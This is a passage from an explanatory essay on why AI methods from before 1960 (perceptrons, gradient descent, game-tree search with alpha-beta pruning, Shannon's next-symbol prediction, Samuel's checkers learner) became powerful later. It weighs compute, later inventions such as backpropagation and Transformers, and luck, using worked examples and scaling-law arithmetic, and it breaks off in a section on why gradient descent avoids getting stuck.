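# Why decades-old AI algorithms became powerful once computing power grew, and how much was luck

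## How the early learning and search methods work

Much of today's artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few methods that researchers published before 1960. They described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, the prediction of text one symbol at a time in 1948, look-ahead search for chess in 1950, step-by-step correction from noisy measurements in 1951, and a neuron that learns from examples in 1958. The language models behind chatbots are very large networks of artificial neurons that learn, through small repeated corrections, to predict the next piece of a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in current AI as ways of harnessing such a predictor. The programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go look ahead through possible moves.

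For a long time, though, the same ideas achieved little. IEEE Spectrum's history *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes researchers who worked for decades on neural networks that took off only recently. By the 1990s the subject was out of fashion in universities.

There are three explanations to test. The first is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a program. The methods may have been sound and the machines too slow. The second is later invention. The 1950s versions may have lacked essential parts, in which case a program from 1958 would still achieve little on a machine from 2026. The third is engineering luck. Success may have depended on tools people had made for other purposes, or on fixes they found by trial and error, and these could easily have been unavailable.

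IEEE Spectrum's account contains evidence for each explanation. Cheap desktop computers gave researchers enough power for networks with many layers, a technique called backpropagation let those networks learn from their mistakes, and the chips that later sped up training came from companies that wanted better graphics in video games. The World Wide Web supplied pictures and text that hardly anyone had posted to train a machine. The explanations can also combine, because an invention may be useless below a certain scale, and researchers can only debug a method that they have the resources to run. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what the old methods do.

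### Artificial neurons and the perceptron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) simplified the nerve cell to a switch that either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches its threshold and no inhibitory input is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes OR if its threshold is one and AND if its threshold is two. A neuron with one excitatory input, one inhibitory input and a threshold of one computes "this and not that". They proved that connecting such neurons can produce a net for any logical expression that is false when nothing is active.

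McCulloch and Pitts give the example of an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for only a moment feels hot. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one tick ago, or if the cold receptor was active three ticks ago and silent two ticks ago. They had to work out this wiring themselves. The theory assumes that a net's structure never changes, so the net doesn't learn.

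In *The Perceptron*, the psychologist Rosenblatt (1958) made the connections adjustable. His design begins with a "retina" of on-off sensors. Association units, wired to the sensors at random, each add up their incoming signals and fire if the total reaches a threshold. These units feed the response units, which give the answer. Every association unit has a "value", the strength of its output, and the system learns by changing these values. In the version he found most efficient, a reward strengthens the active units behind a response that is on and weakens those behind a response that is off; a punishment does the reverse.

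The rule that textbooks now teach as the perceptron rule is a tidier relative of this. Multiply each input by an adjustable number, its weight, and add the results. Output 1 if the sum reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Then correct each weight:

new weight = old weight + (wanted output − actual output) × input

A perceptron with two inputs, a threshold fixed at 1 and both weights starting at 0 can learn OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. Training leaves the weights unchanged when the output is correct. It raises the weight of every active input when the output is 0 but should be 1, and lowers those weights when the output is 1 but should be 0.

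| Inputs | Weighted sum | Output | Wanted | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

On a second pass the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and every answer is right. Two corrections were enough.

When the same perceptron is trained on exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, the first three rows go just as before. In the fourth row the perceptron again outputs 1, but the correct answer is now 0, so the rule subtracts 1 from both weights, which returns them to 0, 0. Every later pass repeats the first.

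A different threshold would not help. The threshold must be above zero, because the output has to be 0 when both inputs are 0. For exclusive-or, each weight alone must reach the threshold while their sum falls short of it, which is impossible because two numbers that each reach a positive threshold cannot add up to less than it. If the four cases are placed at the corners of a square, the perceptron can only draw a straight line and answer 1 on one side of it. For OR, a line that cuts off the corner (0, 0) works. For exclusive-or, the two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, and no single line separates them from the other two, so a faster computer would only repeat the training loop faster without finding weights that work.

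An extra layer removes the obstacle. Let one neuron compute OR and another AND, and let a third fire for "OR and not AND". That is exclusive-or, out of parts that McCulloch and Pitts already had. Rosenblatt's random association units might even include one that happens to act as the AND. His procedure had no way to create one where it was missing, since in his networks only the last layer learned, as Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, points out. (Schmidhuber is a neural-network researcher and a party to several disputes over who deserves credit for what, though this point is plain from Rosenblatt's own description.)

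### Gradient descent

To train the earlier layers, one needs to know how much each weight deep inside the network contributed to a mistake, and in which direction to move it. The step-by-step part of the answer came from statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the setting at which some average response reaches a target, when every single measurement is noisy and nobody knows the shape of the curve. One of their applications was biological testing. Suppose a researcher wants the dose to which half of all animals respond, and each trial gives only a yes or a no. Their rule is

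xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

where xₙ is the current guess, yₙ the reading at that guess, α the target and aₙ the size of the step. Let the target be 0.5, let the steps shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and start at 10 milligrams. The first animal responds (y = 1), so the guess drops by 0.5 to 9.5. The second does not respond (y = 0), and the guess rises by 0.25 to 9.75. The third responds, and the guess falls to about 9.58. The steps have to shrink so that the noise averages out, but slowly enough that the guess can still travel as far as it needs to.

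Robbins and Monro were looking for the point where a curve crosses a target, and they did not write about gradients. But their rule becomes gradient descent if x is a weight in a network, y is the measured slope of the error at that weight, and the target is zero, which is the slope at the bottom of a smooth valley. We then subtract a small multiple of the slope from the weight at each step. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. If the error is (w − 3)², its slope is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a constant step size of 0.25, the weight moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, halving its distance from 3 each time. In practice researchers estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, which makes the estimate noisy, and they call this method stochastic gradient descent. Schmidhuber traces the plain version to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847 and the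 stochastic one to Robbins and Monro.

Two obstacles remained to using this rule to train every layer of a network. First, a threshold neuron has no useful slope, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing. Modern networks therefore use neurons whose output varies gradually with their input. Second, there was no proof from Robbins and Monro that gradient descent would find good weights for a large network. They proved that their guesses converge for a single unknown and a curve that crosses the target once, under restrictions they called severe. The error of a large network depends on millions or billions of weights and may have many valleys. People learned by trying that gradient descent often finds good weights anyway.

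In a multi-layer network, each row of neurons passes its outputs to the next, so the neurons in between can learn to compute intermediate results, such as the AND in the example above. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the slope for every weight in a single sweep.

### Searching a game tree

Look-ahead search involves no learning. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) observed that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines, too many to follow, so he proposed looking only a few moves ahead and giving the resulting positions a rough score.

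The score gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The final score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and pawn, and White has four more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.4 = +1.4. Shannon called the fractional values his own rough estimates. He also warned that such a score misleads in the middle of an exchange. After a player captures a queen, it shows that player a queen ahead even if the opponent can recapture on the next move.

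The program chooses a move by the minimax rule, which assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. White picks the move whose lowest score, over all Black's replies, is highest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the lowest scores for the three moves are +1, −7 and −6. The nine individual scores in the table are invented to fit those lowest scores.

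| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Minimum | Scores that alpha-beta needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 | all of them |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, 0 | −6 | +3, −6 |

White plays A and can count on +1. Move B might have led to +5, but only if Black blundered. In deeper trees, the program works backwards from the final positions in the same way, taking the minimum when it is Black's move and the maximum when it is White's.

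The last column shows a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has examined A, it has found that A guarantees White a score of +1. Black's first reply to B scores −7, so B cannot be better for White than −7, and the program skips the other two replies. Black's first reply to C scores +3, which is better for White than +1, so the program goes on to the second. That reply scores −6, which rules out C, and the program skips the third. It reaches the same decision after scoring six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the score that White can already be sure of, and beta is the corresponding limit for Black, which is used in deeper trees.

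The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried B first, then C, then A, each move would have been better than the one before, and the program would have scored all nine positions. Good guesses about which move to try first therefore save a lot of computing time.

Shannon's paper does not contain this shortcut, but his figures show how badly a program needed one. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, which he considered very optimistic, a single move would take more than 16 minutes. He expected such a program to play weakly as well as slowly. He proposed instead that a program follow captures and checks further than quiet moves and ignore moves that looked pointless. This saves far more work than alpha-beta, which discards only positions that cannot change the answer,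 but it risks discarding a good move that looks bad, such as a sacrifice.

### Predicting the next symbol

Two years before the chess paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated English text as a chain of random choices from 27 symbols, the letters and the space. Choosing every symbol with equal probability produces gibberish. Shannon then used the frequencies of real English, so that E appeared about 12% of the time and W about 2%. Next he made each letter depend on the one before it, so that H often followed T, and then on the two before it, which produced strings such as "PONDENOME OF DEMONSTURES OF THE REPTAGIN". When he switched to whole words, each depending on the previous word, the output included "FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

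Shannon made most of these samples by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then opened it at another page, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the one that followed it. He then repeated the process with the new letter. Common pairs are more likely to turn up first, so this method draws letters with the right probabilities without a table of counts. He would have liked to go on, but noted that "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage."

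Part of that trouble was arithmetic, which a computer could do. A table of letter pairs has 27² = 729 entries, a table of triples has 19,683, and each further letter of context multiplies the size by 27. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, pairs alone need 100 million entries. But most long sequences of words appear in no book, so their count is zero no matter how fast the computer is. Modern language models also give a probability for every possible next symbol, but they compute it with a neural network instead of a table, and can do so even for a passage nobody has written before.

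Shannon also measured the uncertainty about the next symbol by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible symbols and p is the probability of each. In one of his toy languages, the letter A is followed by B four times in five and by C otherwise, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty. After B, A and B are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. He proved that taking more of the preceding text into account never raises the average uncertainty.

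Developers score language models on a closely related quantity, log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right symbol a probability of one in eight would score 3 bits, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of this kind for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, using program code held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as evidence that this basic prediction stage of training is still yielding gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022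 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. These measurements alone don't show how much of the improvement came from larger computers and how much from better methods.

### Compute, FLOP and Elo

Dividing that credit requires a way to measure compute. Researchers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The two-input perceptron above needs three FLOP per answer, two for multiplications and one for an addition. A layer in which 1,000 inputs feed 1,000 neurons needs about two million FLOP. Training takes much more computation than producing a single answer, because the computer must also work out the corrections and repeat the process over many examples. FLOP measure the amount of work, while FLOP per second measure a machine's speed. These two figures aren't enough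 to determine the running time, because a chip can spend much of its time waiting for data.

Compute has grown so much since the 1950s that it is easiest to describe the growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. Traditional chess programs do little floating-point arithmetic, so programmers more often count the positions a program examines.

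For playing strength the usual scale is Elo, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For a player who is d points ahead,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change none of them. For the same reason, ratings from a pool of programs that play only one another can't be compared with human tournament ratings until games have been played between the two pools.

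## What existed by 1960 and what was added later

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) are now succeeding after 80 years of development. He also recalls that steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, and that a separate condenser made them much more efficient 57 years later. Both machines are called steam engines, so dating the technology to 1712 leaves out the condenser. Similarly, whether AI's methods are old depends on which parts the early programs had. The people who wrote those programs described them well.

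### Chess by hand and on the IBM 704

Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote rules for a chess-playing machine in 1948, when no computer could run them. *Chess* (Turing, 1953) describes a version that Turing had worked through with pencil and paper. He considered every move by White and every reply by Black, then followed only checkmates and promising captures, stopping at positions that offered neither. This addresses a problem Shannon also saw, that a position's score is misleading in the middle of an exchange.

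Turing scored a final position by dividing White's material by Black's, because a ratio encourages a player who is ahead to trade pieces. If White has 20 points to Black's 15, exchanging queens (10 points each) leaves 10 to 5. White's lead is still 5 points, but the ratio has risen from 1.33 to 2.

Turing played by these rules in 1952 and lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie, in 29 moves. He called the system a caricature of his own play. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the essay, Turing began to code it for Manchester University's Ferranti Mark I computer but never finished. Dietrich Prinz got a chess program running on that machine in November 1951, but it could only solve problems with a checkmate in two moves. It tried every possibility, several thousand on average, and was much slower than a human player.

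Half a century later, programmers at the company ChessBase turned Turing's rules into working software. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, report that the program takes less than five milliseconds to find a move that took Turing fifteen to twenty minutes, making it about 200,000 times faster. Kasparov, the former world champion, thought it could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move. This is an expert's guess, but it suggests that speed alone could turn the rules of 1948 into a decent player.

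The software's moves also differed from Turing's recorded game in ten places, beginning with the first move. Under his rules, advancing the king's pawn one square gains 0.2 points for the pawn and loses 1 point for exposing the king, for a total of -0.8. Advancing it two squares gains 0.4 and loses 1.4, for a total of -1.0. Turing played two squares, apparently because he assumed the one-square advance was worse and didn't calculate its score. Friedel and Kasparov see alpha-beta pruning in such shortcuts, but that is too generous, because alpha-beta never changes the value of the chosen move and Turing's shortcut led him to a move that scored lower.

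The first complete chess program ran on an IBM 704 in 1957. Alex Bernstein and three colleagues had it pick the seven most plausible moves in each position and look two moves ahead for each side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *The Bernstein Chess Program*. That makes 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) gives the same number and a time of eight minutes, which works out to about six positions a second. The IBM 704 ran about 40,000 instructions a second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *IBM 704*, so each position took about 7,000 instructions. The program could beat an inexperienced player, according to History of Information.

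The computer's slow speed forced the limit of seven moves. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, and following all of them would have produced 810,000 final positions. At six positions a second, choosing one move would have taken more than a day and a half.

Bernstein also lacked an idea, alpha-beta pruning. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, as saying that Turing, Shannon and Bernstein all failed to notice it. If a program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta has to score only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 of those 810,000 positions. That is fewer than the 2,401 that Bernstein's program scored after discarding three quarters of the moves at every step. Real programs never order their moves perfectly, so the true saving would have been smaller. Still, alpha-beta could have made up for much of the speed Bernstein lacked.

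### Samuel's checkers program

By then another IBM employee, Arthur Samuel, had written a checkers program that learned, working in his spare time. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways the program learned on an IBM 704. Both start from the same look-ahead search, which usually went three moves deep at the opening, counting each side's moves separately, and deeper when captures were pending. Samuel allowed about 30 seconds a move, which was enough to generate and score roughly 3,000 positions, based on the running times he lists.

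In the simpler method, the program saved positions it had encountered, along with the scores its look-ahead had given them. If a saved position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, its score already included three more moves of analysis, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With 53,000 positions on magnetic tape, the program became a "better-than-average novice". The computer did limit this method, because Samuel estimated that a real improvement in the middle of the game would need at least 20 times as many positions, and that collecting them would take an "inordinate amount" of play.

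The other way was to learn the score itself. Samuel fixed the value of having more pieces, and the program added a weighted sum of 16 other features of the position, drawn from a list of 38. After each of its moves, the program compared the score it had given the previous position with the score that look-ahead now gave. If the formula had rated a position at +4 and look-ahead returned +7 one move later, the position was better than the formula had indicated, so the features that counted in its favour probably deserved more weight. The program kept a running record of how often each feature pointed in the right direction and set the weights from that record. It moved any feature that was repeatedly the least informative to the back of the list and replaced it with another.

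The program practiced by playing itself, as two players Samuel called Alpha and Beta. (The names have nothing to do with alpha-beta pruning.) Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a formula that no small change could improve.

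In a first series of 28 games, Alpha went from extremely poor play to what Samuel's testers called better than average, but its weights fluctuated widely. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point. Samuel slowed the rate at which new features came in, made three other repairs, and ran a second series. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in that series, lost four and drew six, and its weights became more stable. The program learned to play better than Samuel in eight to ten hours of machine time.

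Samuel's checkers program soon had a reputation for being stronger than it was. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Nealey had not yet won that title, and that he turned a drawn position into a loss with one bad move. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, although the program was running on a computer that did about six times as many operations a second as the 704. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. By the time *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* appeared a year later, Samuel had added alpha-beta pruning and replaced the weighted sum with a better way of combining features, but the program still couldn't outplay masters.

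Samuel's program combined self-play, learned scoring and look-ahead search in the 1950s, but it couldn't create new features. Samuel had supplied all 38, some of them found more or less by accident, and he wrote that nobody had devised a satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. Longer training would not have found a useful pattern unless it was on his list or could be expressed as a combination of features that were.

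### The perceptron and the missing training method

Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron on an IBM 704 before building it in hardware. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes the machine, the Mark I Perceptron, which the US military funded as an experiment in recognising images. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Multiplying 512 inputs by their weights and adding the products takes about a thousand FLOP. Current language models have billions of weights.

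Besides size, the Mark I differed from today's networks in what training could change. As in Samuel's program, training adjusted only the weights of a sum, not the features being summed. Samuel wrote his features by hand, and Rosenblatt got his from random wiring. Today's networks learn their features in the earlier layers, and how to train those layers was still an open question in 1958.

Schmidhuber recounts several partial answers from the 1960s. In Soviet Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method in 1965 that built a network one layer at a time. It fitted each new layer to the data by regression, then used separate data to remove units that did not help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-Ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all layers together by stochastic gradient descent. He and a student trained a five-layer network, with two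 adjustable layers, on classes that no straight line could separate.

Backpropagation is the method that lasted, mainly because it needs little computation. One could find the slope for a weight by changing it slightly and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for every correction. Backpropagation finds all million slopes with roughly the work of three runs. It therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of several hundred thousand for a network of that size, and by more for a larger one.

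Credit for the method of training hidden layers is disputed. In the usual story, which Communications of the ACM follows in outline, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how limited a single layer of weights is, and neural networks dropped out of mainstream AI. In this account, a 1986 article in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought them back by showing how to train hidden layers. Schmidhuber calls the popular version misleading. He traces a precursor to Henry Kelley's 1960 work on control systems and the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. He credits Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982, based on ideas in his 1974 thesis. He credits Rumelhart and his colleagues only with the experiments showing that hidden layers trained this way learn useful features.

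Schmidhuber has a personal stake in this history, but the two accounts disagree more about who deserves credit than about dates. In both, Rosenblatt did not have the method in 1958. By Schmidhuber's dates, the general method was in print for about 15 years during which hardly anyone trained a network with it. He points out that compute became about a thousand times cheaper over those years. That fits the first explanation, but the gap would also fit a simpler one, that few neural-network researchers had heard of Linnainmaa.

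### The parts and their dates

Several other parts of current systems came later still. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each place. The LSTM, which processes text one item at a time, has a protected memory that can carry information across many steps. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives signals and corrections a short route through a deep network. Attention calculates, for each item in a text, how much to draw on each of the others. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, stacks layers of attention and ordinary neurons.

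| Part | First published | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold neuron | 1943 | both, with a smoother response |
| Next-symbol prediction | 1948 | language models |
| Look-ahead search with scored positions | 1950 | game players |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1951 | both |
| Neuron with learned weights | 1958 | both |
| Self-play with learned scoring | 1959 | game players |
| Alpha-beta pruning | late 1950s | chess programs |
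| Backpropagation | 1970; precursor 1960; experiments 1986 | both |
| Convolutional network | 1979 | game players |
| LSTM | 1997 | language models before the Transformer |
| Attention | 2014; a relative in 1991 | language models |
| Residual connections | 2015 | both |
| Transformer | 2017 | language models |

Some of these dates are debatable. The 1991 relative of attention is Schmidhuber's own work, as is the LSTM, where he finds the roots of residual connections. Choosing different rows would also change the impression the table gives. One could split the Transformer into half a dozen parts, for example, or leave out alpha-beta. But regardless of these details, the parts published after 1960 concern how the neurons connect to one another and how the corrections reach them.

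Next-word prediction shows which parts were old and which came later. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek used the probability that one word follows another to help a computer guess what a speaker had said, much as Shannon had done by hand in 1948. According to Communications of the ACM, the group trained its system on 100 million words of legal text that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each sentence took a mainframe a whole night. By the end of the 1990s, the same basic kind of software was sold for home computers. Shannon's idea, with some statistical additions, had needed more data and faster computers to work for speech recognition. The chatbots of the 2020s also predict words, but they use a network design from 2017.

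### What held the early work back, according to the people who did it

Samuel thought the computers of 1959 had enough speed and storage for the kind of learning he used, but that "our knowledge of the basic principles of these techniques is still rudimentary". For neural networks, he thought the problem was their small size. He remarked that it would be unfair to a flatworm to compare its nervous system to the networks of his day, as someone had done with the digital computer.

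Minsky had built a neural network in 1951 with 40 neurons and nearly 300 vacuum tubes, and some part of it was usually broken. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, he recalled giving up on the approach because he had decided that either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", and he couldn't afford to build such a machine. The expense was real, since at the rate of his 1951 device a million neurons would have needed more than seven million tubes. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints the passage and introduces it by saying that Minsky could not afford a few million neurons. That is more definite than Minsky's own account, which he gave 30 years later and which left open whether a bigger machine would have worked.

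By 1981 Minsky was also known for the best-known case against perceptrons, the book *Perceptrons* (1969), which he wrote with Papert. It contains theorems about networks in which only the last layer learns. One concerns parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on, which with two inputs is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that, for any number of inputs, such a network can compute parity only if at least one of the units feeding the final sum receives every input. Otherwise no choice of weights will work, however long the network is trained.

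A perceptron can avoid the limits Minsky and Papert proved if it has a separate unit for each possible picture. But the Mark I's 400 pixels, taken as on or off, allow 2⁴⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10¹²⁰, which is also Shannon's estimate for the number of lines of play in chess. More computing power does not make that many units practical. Networks with trained hidden layers avoid the problem, and Minsky and Papert did not prove similar limits for them. They wrongly believed that extending perceptrons to more layers would prove sterile.

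The book also cannot have started the decline. Liu dates the first slump in neural-network research to about 1965, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to other kinds of AI and Rosenblatt's group began to run out of money. Schmidhuber adds that research continued outside the English-speaking countries through the 1960s and 1970s.

The strongest case for compute comes from a later recollection by Peter Norvig, who became a research director at Google. He heard Hinton talk about neural networks at Berkeley in about 1981, then built one in the lab with his fellow students. It learned exclusive-or and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and they gave up. In the interview that Liu quotes, Norvig guessed that with today's computing power it would have finished in about five seconds. He may be right, but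 a network can also fail to settle because its steps are too large or its program has a mistake, and a faster computer would not fix either problem.

The claim that AI's algorithms are old therefore holds best for game playing. By 1960 people had written down look-ahead search, alpha-beta pruning and learning from self-play, and Samuel had most of this running on one machine. For language models, the claim holds for the goal and the correction rule. For neural networks in general, it is only half true. The networks of 1958 could not train their own hidden layers, so calling them the same algorithm as a Transformer leaves out the later invention of a way to train those layers.

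Documents can establish who wrote what, and when, but they are much weaker evidence on why the old programs stayed weak. Samuel, Minsky and Norvig each had an opinion about what more speed would have done, but none of them had a machine that could test it. Nobody in 1960 could run Samuel's learning procedure for a billion games, or give a perceptron a million random features and test it on photographs. Someone has to run the old methods at that scale now to learn whether they would have worked.

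## Why the same method can improve with more computation

We can work out on paper some of how faster machines would have improved the old methods. This calculation is short for look-ahead search, but most of the answer for learning came from measurements that nobody could have made in 1960.

### The cost of looking further ahead

If every position offers b moves and a program looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, plain minimax has to score b^d final positions. Programmers call each of these moves a ply, a term Samuel introduced. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average for chess at about 35 moves per position, so looking four plies ahead means scoring 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions.

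Alpha-beta examines far fewer final positions if it always tries the best move first. For an even depth the number is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which for four plies of chess is 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449. The exponent is halved because the program needs two proofs, each of which checks every move for only one side. Suppose the position is worth +1 to White. To show that White can get at least +1, the program needs only one good White move at each turn but must check every Black reply. To show that White can get no more, it must check every White move but needs only one good Black reply to each. Each proof requires 35² = 1,225 final positions, and the two proofs share one position.

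| Plies | Minimax | Alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 3,001,249 |

Searching two plies deeper with minimax takes 1,225 times as much computation. The same increase lets ideal alpha-beta search four plies deeper. A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore search about two plies deeper with minimax in the same time (log 1,000 / log 35 = 1.94), and about four plies deeper with ideal alpha-beta. Each further thousandfold increase in speed adds the same number of plies, so depth grows steadily as long as computer speed keeps multiplying.

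Real programs come close to the ideal. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) lists four chess programs that searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. By the formula, even a factor of 2.2 reduces search depth by less than half a ply. Programs order moves well by searching one ply deep, then two, then three, storing the best move for each position and trying it first the next time. In the chess and checkers programs that Plaat and colleagues tested, the first move tried was good enough to cut off the rest about nine times in ten or more.

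Storing positions also saves work when different orders of moves lead to the same position. In chess, this reduced the minimum number of positions to search by a factor of four at a depth of nine plies. But the tables had about two million entries, whereas Samuel had kept his 53,000 positions on magnetic tape. Later computers improved search because they had more memory as well as more speed, and programmers had to invent ways to use that memory.

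These formulas give search depth, not playing strength. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose a queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. A program that searches eight plies deep may score this as losing four pawns but keeping the queen, because the queen's capture now lies just beyond the search depth. Measuring how many Elo points an extra ply adds requires playing games.

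### A scaling law for learning

A neural network has no equivalent of a ply. Researchers instead train the same design at several sizes, measure the error each time, and fit a curve. A common form of this scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, which for a language model is its log-perplexity on text held back from training, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, for instance because nobody can predict every next word. The difference, L − E, is the reducible error. A sets how large this error is at the start, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

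Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after the prediction stage of training. According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, loss within one family of designs follows a regular curve for each of compute, amount of data and network size.

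Halving the reducible error requires 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If the exponent a is 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million times as much. The table shows an invented case with that exponent, a floor of 1 and a starting loss of 2.

| Compute | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

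If a researcher runs the same method on a computer ten times faster, the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.89. A luckier random starting point or a small change to the program might lower it as much. If compute becomes a thousand times cheaper in 15 years, as Schmidhuber estimates for the years after 1970, each tenfold increase in compute for the same money takes five years, and halving the reducible error takes thirty. A researcher could spend most of a career on this method and reasonably conclude that it had stalled.

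It's also hard to distinguish a method that is improving slowly from one that has nearly stopped improving. A second method with a floor of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.8 would also start at a loss of 2.00 and fall to 1.89 with ten times the compute, so nobody could tell the two methods apart from those two runs. After a millionfold increase, however, the second method would be stuck at 1.87, while the first would have reached 1.50.

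A curve like this could have made a good method look hopeless, but the example isn't evidence that the networks of the 1960s followed one. Its exponent was chosen for easy arithmetic, and measured exponents differ between designs, including between LSTMs and Transformers.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted a curve to published image-recognition results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They found that halving the error took more than 5,000 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,500 to 17,500. The models also differed in design, so the fit does not isolate the effect of compute.

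They compared this with a minimum from statistical theory. Prediction error generally falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. If the number of weights has to grow in proportion, it must also at least quadruple. Training compute is proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights, so it grows by a factor of at least 16. This lower bound is correct but of little use for planning if the actual increase is a factor of 5,000.

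### Why gradient descent does not get stuck

A curve like this can continue only if large networks can be trained, and there were two good reasons to doubt that they could. Gradient descent might get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. An overparameterised network, which has more weights than training examples, might also simply memorise the examples.

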